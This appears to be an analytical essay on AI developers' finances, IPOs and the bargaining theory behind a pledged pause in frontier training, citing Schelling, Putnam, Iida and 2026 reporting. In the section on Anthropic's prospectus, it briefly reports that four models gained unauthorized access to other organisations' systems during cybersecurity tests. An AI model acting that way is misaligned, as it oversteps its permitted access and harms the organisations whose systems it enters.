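Investors reacted more strongly to Anthropic's sales figures. In October the company told private investors that quarterly revenue had risen 45 per cent to nearly $17 billion. Some had hoped for more and began to consider a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, according to *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026). If investors will consider cutting a valuation by a quarter because sales grew too slowly, a chief executive has to worry most about how customers will react to a pledge.

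### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses that pay this way provided about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of their contracts let them reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. A customer that prefers a rival's new model can therefore move its spending long before a pause ends.

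Customers already showed something like this in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, a 47 per cent increase, compared with 144 per cent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributed much of the slowdown to the models, since users disliked several Claude Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

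Even in this bad quarter, revenue grew by almost half. Customers who already used Claude mostly kept using it and spent more. If a model were late, Anthropic would probably lose new business first and existing business later, so a pause of a month or two might do little visible damage.

Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges made some start-up customers of Anthropic and OpenAI nervous, though she thought the effect on the two companies' planned listings was unclear. Start-ups have more reason to worry than a bank that uses Claude to summarise documents, because many of them design products expecting the next model to be better. Their nervousness is some evidence that customers took the pledges seriously, but we cannot infer from it how many would leave.

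If all the leading developers paused together, these customers would have no better model to switch to. They might still delay a project, or use a cheaper model from a developer outside the agreement. Models that anyone can download would be especially attractive, since no pledge by Anthropic or OpenAI can take them off the market.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the danger with long contracts. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years and give up the right to cancel. In two-level terms, the discount is a side payment to customers, who agree in return to stay even if the release schedule changes. Most customers have not made that commitment. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's rate.

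### Computing bills that continue during a pause

Anthropic has to reserve computing power years before it knows how much it will sell. On 10 November its commitments stood at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, so the monthly average will rise to about $9.8 billion from October 2027 through 2030.

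Anthropic owes at least $276 billion of these commitments to the three largest cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it. Pausing training would therefore not delay the payments, although the late opening of a data centre would.

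In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, make debts fall due early and endanger its access to computing power. A supplier could therefore end a pause simply by insisting on payment from a company whose revenue had fallen, even if it had no objection to the pause itself.

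Such contracts also change who bears the cost of a pause. In the invented example, company A's cloud partner refused any pause longer than six months. If the partner receives the same fee throughout, it has less reason to refuse, but A's investors must pay for idle machines. Suppose the contract raised the partner's ideal pause from 3 months to 5 and cut the investors' from 2.5 months to 1.5. The partner would then accept up to ten months, but A's limit would fall from five months to three, because the investors would refuse anything longer.

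Some contracts are more flexible. According to inter.capital, an investment site, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore stop paying three months into a long pause. Musk could also withdraw the capacity if he thought Anthropic had become too strong a rival, which gives him influence at both levels, like Nvidia's Huang.

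OpenAI has large commitments too, though less is public about them. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or almost $15 billion a month if spread evenly. But he was describing a long programme that OpenAI could still revise, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's contracts. Google, Meta and SpaceX own many of their data centres, so if they paused training, they could use the machines for other products or rent them out.

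Anthropic continued to commit to more computing power after Amodei called for pacing. Rijo notes that its Google commitment alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the filings of 26 October and 2 November. Pacing allows training to continue, but a company that expected to need far less computing power is unlikely to have signed. Each new contract also gives Anthropic's investors another reason to resist a full pause later.

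### What a month's delay would cost

Anthropic has not published the cost of a month's delay, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Delay here means that the company stops training and research but keeps selling its existing models.

| Item | Effect per month | How calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Research capacity that might stand idle | Up to $4.7 billion | 80 per cent of the $5.9 billion bill |
| Sales lost if growth slips by a month | About $0.7 billion at first | Third-quarter growth of 47 per cent |
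| Saving if the company drops short-term rentals | Up to $1.7 billion | $5.0 billion spent in the third quarter |

The first row relies on Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Four-fifths of the computing budget therefore went to future models. The estimate is a maximum, because safety research would presumably continue during a pause and the company could move some machines to other work.

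The second row assumes that new models cause all of Anthropic's growth. At the third quarter's rate, revenue rises by almost 14 per cent a month, so a month's delay would lower revenue in each later month by about 12 per cent. The loss would be smaller if growth slows, as it probably will, but could be much larger if a rival kept training.

A pause would not necessarily leave Anthropic short of cash. The $5.9 billion bill comes due with or without a pause, so pausing would not add to that month's costs. Even with no revenue, $131 billion would cover such bills for 22 months, leaving aside wages and other expenses. Investors would lose time, because the company would reach its next model a month later, having paid for another month of computing.

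That lost time may cost an investor more than anything in the table. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, delaying all future profits by one month takes about $12 billion off the value of a $1.5 trillion company. A short pause could therefore seem affordable to a board concerned with cash but expensive to shareholders concerned with the share price.

### Whether slowing down can save money

Some investors replied in September that slower training might help the developers' finances. One trader quoted by 张 argued that existing models were productive enough to drive enormous demand for computing power, so slower development would hurt sentiment more than business. Others suspected that the companies wanted an excuse to spend less.

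Anthropic's accounts give this reply some support. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. According to Rijo, it blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. If a pause in training freed enough machines to serve customers, the company could stop renting at those prices. That would save up to $1.7 billion a month, which is more than the first month's lost sales, and Anthropic would have about $1 billion more cash than without the pause.

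But leaving capacity idle saves money only while Anthropic has short-term rentals to cancel, because it can't cancel most of its long contracts. It also needs customers to keep paying well for aging models. Deirdre Bosa, a CNBC reporter whom 张 also quotes, argued that the valuations depend on continued progress at the frontier, particularly with downloadable models close behind. If competitors catch up, Anthropic will have to cut prices.

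The reply is therefore strongest for a brief pause that rivals match, and at a company that is short of computing power. It weakens with each month of the pause and hardly applies to a year-long unilateral one. A chief executive could use it to persuade investors to accept a pause of two or three months, about as long as the wait in Amodei's proposed law.

### Two decisions about going public

OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about which investors to answer to. Both had prepared for a listing in June. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. R&D World reported that in the same week, while seeking investors' money, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

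Altman then said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported in September. Public companies have to publish results every quarter, and their share prices change every second. Bosa thought it would be extremely hard for any of them to tell shareholders that growth needed to slow. A private company can explain a training delay in confidence to a few large funds.

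But OpenAI has only exchanged one group of investors for another. The private investors it approached for $30 billion were considering a valuation that also depends on rapid progress. A few large funds can negotiate terms, share information and refuse together more easily than scattered shareholders can. If OpenAI needs another funding round next year, it will have to satisfy them again.

Anthropic raised its money upfront by selling shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced the week before. Up to 20 per cent of the offering was set aside for retail investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Trading began on 19 November, and AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described buyers who went ahead despite fears of an AI bubble and public anxiety about the technology.

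The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price. Amodei's support for pacing clearly did not deter investors. They may have thought the slowdown was unlikely, or that a cautious developer would be safer to own.

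For the next year or two, Anthropic may have more freedom to pause than OpenAI. Its new shareholders have little effective voting power and cannot take back the money from the offering. They can lower the share price by selling, which would hurt employees and make later fundraising more expensive, but they cannot stop the company from paying its bills. OpenAI has no daily share price, but it still needs its investors to agree to the next payment.

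Some investors wanted Anthropic to be more cautious. In October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Amodei to delay the company's IPO, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Levine warned that a catastrophic accident after the IPO could lower the share price, and he wanted the company to deal with safety and governance first, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

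Levine had little power to insist. The city's stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which cited CNBC. That is about 0.003 per cent of the $330 billion he oversees. But a pension fund with such a small stake might want a longer pause than a specialist technology investor does, because it would lose almost nothing if Anthropic's profits came late, while an AI catastrophe could damage everything else it owns. If funds like this come to own more of Anthropic, its investors could come to prefer a longer pause.

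### What Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus

A company can use a prospectus to seek investors' consent in advance. It describes what may go wrong, and people who cannot accept those risks are free not to buy. Those who do buy have less ground for complaint if a disclosed risk comes about, and in the United States they usually find it harder to sue.

Anthropic's section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, Mills reports. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that model capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be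 unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

On the cover page, Anthropic also disclosed the trust's power and the directors' duty to the public, so nobody who bought the shares could reasonably expect profit to determine every decision.

The company asked investors for much less on slowing down. Mowshowitz concluded that the October version kept to the conditional terms of Amodei's September essay, and he thought it played down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. The company therefore did not ask investors to approve a long unilateral pause, and their buying shares does not show that they would approve one.

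The business plan may even have led investors to expect the opposite. In Mowshowitz's reading, the plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. That same autumn, Amodei asked legislators to limit the speed of that process. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind everyone and slow AI-assisted research without stopping it. But an investor who paid for the fastest version of the plan has a fair reason to resist the limits.

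In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, Rijo reports. Meeting that definition would bring extra safety rules into force under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it must take as its models improve. Morningstar analysts had told investors to look for this kind of information, since stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit how the company sells its best models.

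Such warnings are still weak evidence of consent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the company had written at length about dangers to shareholders but said little about dangers to everyone else. Few people read 69,800 words before buying shares, and those who do cannot learn from a general warning whether to expect a delay of two weeks or a year. Many shareholders may have bought because they expected the price to rise.

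On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in general releases of new advanced models. Shareholders who disliked the pause could sell, but the company had warned them that safety might conflict with growth, and it already had the money from the offering.

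## Tying one's own hands to gain bargaining power

A chief executive whose backers are hard to satisfy can offer a rival less, and may get better terms as a result. Thomas Schelling explained why in a 1956 article and again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a passage that Putnam quotes, he wrote that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". If both sides prefer a deal to no deal and one can no longer give way, only the other can prevent a breakdown.

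In one of Schelling's examples, a union wants $2 and expects management to counter with $1.60. The union's leaders persuade the members that management can afford $2, and perhaps even that any leader who settles for much less is incompetent. Management then faces negotiators who would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60.

Putnam restated the point in terms of win-sets. The larger a negotiator's win-set appears to be, the further the other side can push. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would put the treaty's approval at serious risk. By the same reasoning, Putnam expected a debtor country's president to get better terms from foreign creditors if he was politically weak at home.

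A negotiator can go too far in tying their own hands. If one side narrows its win-set a little, perhaps by requiring a larger majority, the deals it likes least drop out. If it then requires unanimity, there may be no deal left that both sides can ratify. Negotiators who complain about their own side also make their promises less believable. Before the Bonn summit, American negotiators had to convince their partners that domestic politics limited what Carter could promise on oil, but also that he could deliver what he did promise.

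### When both companies tie their hands

In the invented example, suppose a side payment has raised company A's limit to six months, so the ratifiers at both companies would accept any joint pause up to that length. A's chief executive wants three months and B's wants seven. Each loses one point for every month the pause differs from the length they want. If neither has leverage over the other, they settle halfway, at five months.

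Now suppose A's chief gets the board to cap any pause at four months and announces the cap before the talks. B's chief accepts four months and loses three points, because refusing would mean no pause and a loss of seven. If B alone had promised never to sign for less than 5.5 months, A's chief would have accepted that, losing 2.5 points instead of the three lost without a deal. If both make these commitments, no pause length satisfies both.

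| | B stays flexible | B insists on at least 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5 months: A loses 2, B loses 2 | 5.5 months: A loses 2.5, B loses 1.5 |
| **A insists on at most 4 months** | 4 months: A loses 1, B loses 3 | No pause: A loses 3, B loses 7 |

Game theorists call this pattern *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve loses, but a crash is the worst result for both. Likewise, each chief does best by committing alone and worst when both commit.

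The risk is much greater for B, because a breakdown means no pause at all, which is three months short of what A's chief wants and seven short of what B's chief wants. A's chief gains on average by committing if the chance that B will also commit is below two in three, while B's chief gains only if the chance that A will commit is below one in nine. When companies bargain over the length of a pause, tying hands therefore tends to favour the less cautious one.

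If A announces its cap first and B hears of it before making its own commitment, B can give way, so a breakdown is most likely when the companies commit simultaneously. Musk, Altman and Hassabis named no terms when they endorsed Amodei's essay, so they gained no leverage, but they also avoided committing themselves to incompatible terms.

Real commitments are usually less rigid than these. In a 2005 model, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar studied leaders who make public demands before a negotiation and suffer politically at home if they settle for less. If only one leader makes such a demand, that leader gains leverage. If both would suffer about equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by making a high demand whatever the other does, but they then make demands that cannot both be met, and both end up worse off than if neither had made a public demand.

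The two researchers later applied the idea to military crises in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*. They found that war becomes possible when both sides commit publicly, even if each knows exactly what the other wants. They regard this as a reason to negotiate in secret. Rival AI companies cannot easily follow that advice, because secret talks between competitors about slowing down would look much like a cartel under antitrust law.

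### Which backers a chief executive can cite

Chief executives who cite their investors are usually arguing for a shorter pause, while those who cite their safety staff are arguing for a longer one. For example, developer A's chief executive might tell developer B's that A's investors would never accept a five-month pause, and B's chief executive might reply that B's researchers would revolt if it lasted only four months.

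A claim that investors would block a long pause is easier to believe than a claim that researchers would block a short one. Without a deal there is no pause, and investors who want a short pause may well prefer none to a long one, but researchers who want a long pause should still prefer four months to nothing. B's staff, whose ideal is five months, would accept any pause up to ten, so B's chief cannot truthfully say that they would block a pause of four. That claim becomes plausible only if the staff think a token pause is worse than none, or expect a refusal to bring a better offer. Otherwise B's chief has to create a lower limit, for instance by publicly promising never to sign a deal for a pause below it.

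Investors and safety staff can both support a demand for inspection. A's investors will accept stopping for several months only if they trust B to stop as well, and its safety staff want B to stop for its own sake. A's chief can therefore cite both groups when asking for strict checks on B.

The heads of the leading AI companies differ in whom they can cite as a constraint when they bargain. Musk can hardly tell a rival that his shareholders would stop him, because he controls SpaceX so completely. Amodei would not be very convincing if he blamed Anthropic's investors either, because they have little voting power and the company has plenty of cash. He could more plausibly cite the staff or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, both of which would mostly support caution. Altman can cite the private investors OpenAI still needs, but he can't blame public shareholders because the company delayed its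 listing.

Amodei has also cited a limit that none of his backers sets, the American lead over Chinese companies. Rivals can estimate that lead themselves, so he has less room to exaggerate this limit than he would if he cited private conversations with investors.

### How often leaders tie their hands

Political scientists have found few leaders who behave as Schelling's argument suggests. In 1993 Putnam, Peter Evans and a third editor published *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a collection of eleven studies of international bargaining. Evans reported in the final chapter that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and seldom gained much when they did. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, cited that chapter as evidence against Schelling's argument. He had written the introduction to *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, and his paper defended a rival theory.

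In Moravcsik's theory, leaders usually prefer to "cut slack", or loosen the limits that people at home place on them. A government can negotiate privately and then present parliament with a finished treaty to accept or reject. By then, reopening the talks would be slow and might wreck the deal. A chief executive could do the same by bringing the board a joint pledge that a rival has already signed.

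Moravcsik expects leaders to cut slack when they care more about reaching an agreement than about who gets the better terms, while groups at home care more about the terms. Amodei seems to fit, since he has asked for a law that would bind his own company. A chief executive who saw pacing mainly as a nuisance would have more reason to let investors set a tight limit.

Leaders also dislike losing their freedom. In 1981 Nigel Lawson, then at the British Treasury, argued that joining the European Monetary System would help the government keep monetary policy tight when colleagues wanted to relax it before an election. Margaret Thatcher repeatedly refused to join in the 1980s because she thought membership would restrict her "freedom of maneuver".

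Reiter (2025) similarly argues in the introduction to *Untied Hands* that governments since 1945 have rarely tied their hands when promising to go to war, despite decades of theory that assumes they do. Every alliance treaty from that period is worded flexibly enough that a member can stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Governments have also not let computers start a war automatically, although that would make a threat very believable.

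Reiter limits his claim to war, where a government that cannot back out may face destruction. He expects people to tie their hands more readily when credibility matters more to them than flexibility. A mistaken six-month pause would be expensive for an AI company but would probably not destroy it, so his findings do not rule out binding pledges between companies, though they do suggest that the exit clauses would deserve a close reading.

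Deliberate hand-tying is rare, but this is not strong evidence against Schelling's basic point, because a leader whose parliament is already difficult can benefit without making it more so. Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied the negotiations over the European Union's Treaty of Amsterdam and found that moderately divided governments tended to do best, while highly divided ones did poorly. This fits Putnam's warning that some constraint helps but too much does not.

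Hawkish leaders can also end up with poor results. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models negotiations in which voters judge candidates by what they expect from them in future. In this model, a hawkish leader may reject a deal that would benefit both sides, and in extreme cases may accept a worse deal than a dovish leader would.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments test Schelling's claim more directly, because the researchers decide who can make a commitment. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer offered a split, and if the responder refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

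In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share that nobody could lower afterwards. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal. But the responders committed to about half of the money, or slightly more. They gained from being able to commit, but much less than the theory predicts.

In another version, both people could commit at the same time. Both sides mostly committed to an equal split, although Schelling's reasoning implies a risk of breakdown in this case. After some practice, people wasted almost no money in either version with commitments, while failed deals remained common in the version without them. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results.

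The experiment is reassuring only where both sides recognise the same fair division. With 12 euros, an even split is the obvious one. Five months is halfway between what the two chiefs want, but A's investors could object that their own ideal is far shorter. Companies that disagree about how to measure capability have no obvious halfway point.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe two earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders set a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Many chose a penalty too small to bind them, although proposers conceded more to responders whose commitments were binding. Responders behaved no differently when they learned what the proposer had committed to, which suggests that people may underestimate the risk that bargaining will break down.

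Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people bargain through delegates and found that sending a delegate helped the sender when the other side could see how the delegate was paid. A similar effect could occur between AI companies. If a rival can read in a public filing that a chief executive earns a bonus for growth, it has reason to believe the executive will resist a long pause.

A pause also resembles a public good, because everybody benefits from a lower risk of disaster, no matter who pauses. A model by Konrad and Thum predicts that a commitment by one side makes agreement on a public good less likely when neither side knows the other's costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested this prediction in a laboratory. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for motives other than money. The evidence that one-sided commitments make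 such agreements less likely is therefore weak, though people playing for small sums may be more generous than companies with billions at stake.

### Tying hands in order to be believed

Besides tying its hands to get better terms, as discussed so far, a company can do so to convince a rival that it will keep its word. The first use narrows the company's own win-set, while the second can widen the rival's.

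Before any side payment, A's investors would accept a pause of up to three months if they thought B was 50 per cent likely to match it. If B raised their confidence to 90 per cent, they would accept up to 4.6 months. B's chief, who wants seven months, would get closer to that by becoming more trustworthy, without making any threat.

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon compared two ways a leader can make a promise believable. The leader can tie hands by making a public commitment, which creates an *audience cost*, a penalty for backing down that the leader suffers only after breaking the promise. Or the leader can *sink costs* by spending money at the outset, as a government does when it mobilises troops. That money is gone whether or not the leader keeps the promise.

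A chief executive who tells staff and the press that training will stop for four months creates an audience cost. A company that holds back a finished model sinks costs, because it cannot recover the sales it loses in the meantime. The release pause Anthropic announced on 30 November is mainly a sunk cost. It is evidence of how much the company will give up now, but it does not bind the company to anything next year.

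In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they suffer no penalty if they keep their promises. But a leader who has tied his hands may be unable to back out of a war. Reiter thinks this risk usually leads governments to prefer sinking costs, which keeps their options open.

Audience costs also depend on whether the audience objects when a leader backs down. Park (2019) argues in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining* that people do not always punish leaders for this, so a public commitment does not always tie a leader's hands. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that this punishment is hard to measure, because leaders who expect it to be severe avoid making promises they might break. The cases researchers can observe are therefore likely to be those in which the punishment for backing down was mild.

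Some of an AI company's most powerful audiences would be pleased if it broke a pledge to pause development, because investors would profit sooner and customers would get a better model. The punishment would have to come from safety staff, legislators, rivals, or people the company hopes to hire. A pledge made only to shareholders would therefore create almost no audience cost.

### Embedded evaluators

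The outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic matter because nobody can punish a breach that stays secret. Amodei called embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

Suppose A could gain two points by secretly restarting training during a pause, and would lose four if anyone exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 25 per cent, A expects to lose only one point and so has a reason to cheat. If evaluators raise the chance to 90 per cent while the penalty stays the same, A expects to lose 3.6 points and does better by keeping its word.

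Evaluators give a rival little reason to concede, since they do not stop Anthropic from agreeing to a longer or shorter pause. They mainly make Anthropic's promises easier to trust, and they would be more useful once there is a limit on pace for them to check.

Anthropic chose this arrangement and could presumably end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. But if Anthropic dismissed its evaluators during a pause, rivals would immediately suspect that it had something to hide, which gives it a reason to keep them. The strength of that reason depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission and on who pays them. A company that could quietly withdraw access or edit the evaluators' reports would not be tying its hands much.

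Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators. If such a law covered Anthropic too, he could no longer choose whether to admit them. It would also help with the matching problem, because A's investors need to know what is happening at B, which evaluators at A cannot tell them.

### David Sacks's dare

The former Trump official David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In the post that Berkowitz quotes, Sacks wrote that a refusal would show that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

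Sacks was trying to create an audience cost that neither company had chosen. Amodei had proposed a slowdown that depended on others. After the dare, a company that kept to those terms risked looking insincere to people in Washington, whose help it needed for the later steps of the plan.

The dare tests sincerity only if a sincere company could pass it. A's investors originally accepted five months if B matched the pause and one month if it did not. Suppose A's chief sincerely wants a three-month joint pause, and Sacks dares the company to pause that long alone. The investors would refuse, and A would fail the test for what looks like the same reason as a company whose chief never meant to pause.

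A shorter test would be more informative. If Sacks had asked for one month, A could have passed, while a company that only wanted rules to hamper its rivals might have found even that too great a sacrifice. Anthropic's later actions resemble this smaller test. It let evaluators in, took first steps towards Amodei's proposed rules, and then paused general releases of new advanced models. These measures required some sacrifice and did not depend on a rival's consent, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the September essay. They are still far from the industry-wide slowdown Amodei asked for.

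Accepting the dare in full would also have reduced bargaining power. A company that has already slowed down has less left to trade, because its rivals benefit whether or not they do anything in return. A unilateral pause that makes A more believable can therefore make B less willing to offer concessions for A's restraint. A pause of fixed length reduces this problem, since A can offer to extend it if B joins.

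### When to believe a limit that a leader chose

A rival should be most sceptical of a limit that the chief executive invented for the negotiation and can remove afterwards. Suppose A has capped its pause at four months and B insists on five. A's chief executive would lose two points by giving in, plus any penalty for removing the cap, and three points if there were no deal. The cap therefore holds only if the penalty is more than one point.

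B's chief needs a much stronger commitment. If A insisted on five months, B's chief would lose two points by giving in, plus the penalty for breaking the public promise, but would lose seven with no deal. The promise would therefore hold only if the penalty exceeded five points. This makes the people who most want a pause the least believable when they threaten to reject a short one.

The cost of removing a limit depends largely on who has to agree:

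| Limit | What it would take to remove it |
|---|---|
| The chief executive's own public promise | A new announcement and some embarrassment |
| A cap set by the board | Another vote by the same directors |
| Investors who would refuse to fund a long pause | Other investors, or enough cash to do without them |
| Researchers who would resign | Replacements who can do the same work |
| A legal requirement | A decision by the legislature |

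A board's cap may add little bargaining power if the chief executive dominates the board. A threatened staff revolt is also less convincing when management has encouraged it. OpenAI helped word the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, so a rival would be wise not to treat its signatures as proof that Altman's hands were tied.

Limits that existed before the talks are easier to believe. The US Senate's two-thirds rule was almost two centuries old when Carter's negotiators cited it to the Panamanians, so nobody could accuse them of inventing it. Anthropic likewise set up its trust years before the argument over pacing. But a rival also has to know how a limit works, and the trust's agreement was still private in the autumn. A rival that does not know who may overrule the trustees cannot tell how firmly they bind Amodei.

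A company can try to remove its own discretion by writing rules that take effect automatically when a model reaches some level of capability. These rules are convincing only if the company cannot easily rewrite them, and Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The other side can test a claimed limit. Putnam noted that opponents may demand that a negotiator secure "negotiating room" at home before the talks begin. B could refuse to discuss the length of a pause until A's board and main investors had authorised anything up to six months. If A's chief was bluffing about a limit of four months, the authorisation would remove that excuse. If the investors really would not go beyond four, B would learn this before publicly promising a pause that A could never match.

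## When a company's own backers make it break a pledge

Some chief executives learn what their backers will accept only after signing a pledge. The company may then break a pledge its leader meant to keep, which Putnam called *involuntary defection*. In *voluntary defection*, the leader could keep the pledge but prefers to break it.

A rival that has paused its own training is equally exposed whether a company's leader cheats or is overruled by investors, but it should respond differently to each. A threat to resume training may deter a leader who is thinking of cheating, but it achieves much less when investors have already overruled the leader. The rival may then do better to offer those investors a shorter pause or stricter checks on itself.

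Putnam's two main examples come from trade policy. In the Kennedy Round, a set of tariff talks that ended in 1967, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule that based the duty on some imported chemicals on the higher price of American ones. But Congress did not pass the law needed to end it. Soon afterwards, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan promised President Richard Nixon that Japan would restrain its textile exports, but its textile industry and trade ministry refused to go along.

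Both governments eventually did what they had promised. Japan accepted limits in 1971, after American threats and with compensation for its textile makers. The United States dropped the American Selling Price in 1979, after the Tokyo Round of trade talks. Robert Strauss, who had led the American side in those talks, recalled spending as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and members of Congress as with foreign governments. Putnam thought Strauss's ability to win domestic support was one of his great strengths in negotiating with other countries.

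Fear of involuntary defection can prevent a deal that both leaders want. Between 1985 and 1987 the West Germans doubted that Ronald Reagan could get a cut in the American budget deficit through Congress, even if he sincerely promised one. Putnam considered this doubt a key obstacle to economic cooperation. The same fear was prominent at Bonn, and Carter told the press afterwards that each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver".

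### Why leaders sign what their backers refuse

A negotiator who knew exactly what the backers would accept would have no reason to bring them anything else. Putnam made this point in a footnote, and the political scientist Keisuke Iida developed it into formal models in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993). Iida found that ratification can fail when negotiators lack full information about their own side, though such negotiators may still do better on average than those who need nobody's consent.

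In a 1996 model of involuntary defection, Iida again found that uncertainty about what people at home want is crucial to explaining why ratification fails. A sincere and careful leader can therefore still sign a deal that fails ratification.

Suppose company A's chief executive does not know how long a pause the investors would accept. He knows only that their limit is somewhere between three and seven months, with every length equally likely. If he promises x months, the investors accept with probability (7 − x)/4. The results depend on what happens after a refusal:

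| Promise (months) | Chance that investors accept (per cent) | Average pause if a refusal means no pause (months) | Average pause if investors end it at their limit (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.5 | 87.5 | 3.06 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 75 | 3.00 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

If a pledge delivers nothing when the backers refuse it, the chief's best promise is a pause of 3.5 months. That promise fails one time in eight, even though he has calculated correctly and means to keep it. Compared with a risk-free promise of three months, it adds only about two days of pause on average. A chief who thought a broken pledge did as much harm as losing a month of pause would promise the three months.

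The incentive reverses if the investors let a pause begin and end it only when it reaches their limit. A promise of seven months then produces the longest average pause, five months, although the chief will almost certainly break the promise. Someone who cares only about slowing AI might consider that a good result, but Company B would not, since it stopped for seven months because A had promised to do the same.

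If the chief asked the investors first and learned their true limit, he could promise exactly that, and the average pause would be five months with no broken pledges. But in Iida's 1996 model, polling people at home before a negotiation can lead them to vote strategically, which worsens the leader's constraints.

Company A's investors have a strong reason to lie when the chief asks for the longest pause they would accept. If their ideal pause is three months, they would accept up to six. But if they tell him six, he will promise six, which they like no better than no pause, so they do better to say three and get the pause they want. The chief could test their answer by bringing them a longer deal, but Iida found that the chance to renegotiate also encourages strategic voting, since investors may hold out for a shorter pause.

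The chief therefore learns less from consulting investors than it seems, particularly when he has promised to follow their answer. He may learn more from what they have accepted before, or from asking them to approve a specific text that a rival has already signed and will not renegotiate.

### Why outsiders struggle to tell the two kinds apart

When company A restarts training in the third month of a five-month pause, company B sees the restart but not the argument that led to it. A's chief may say that the investors threatened to withhold money. Putnam warned that outsiders may find it hard to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, partly because a negotiator who defects by choice has reason to claim it was forced.

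The excuse protects the leader's reputation. If B blames A's investors, it may still trust the leader's next promise, or agree to a shorter pause that the investors will tolerate. So a leader who never meant to keep the pledge will give the same explanation as one whose investors forced the break. Investors could contradict it, but they seldom want to quarrel publicly with the head of a company whose shares they own.

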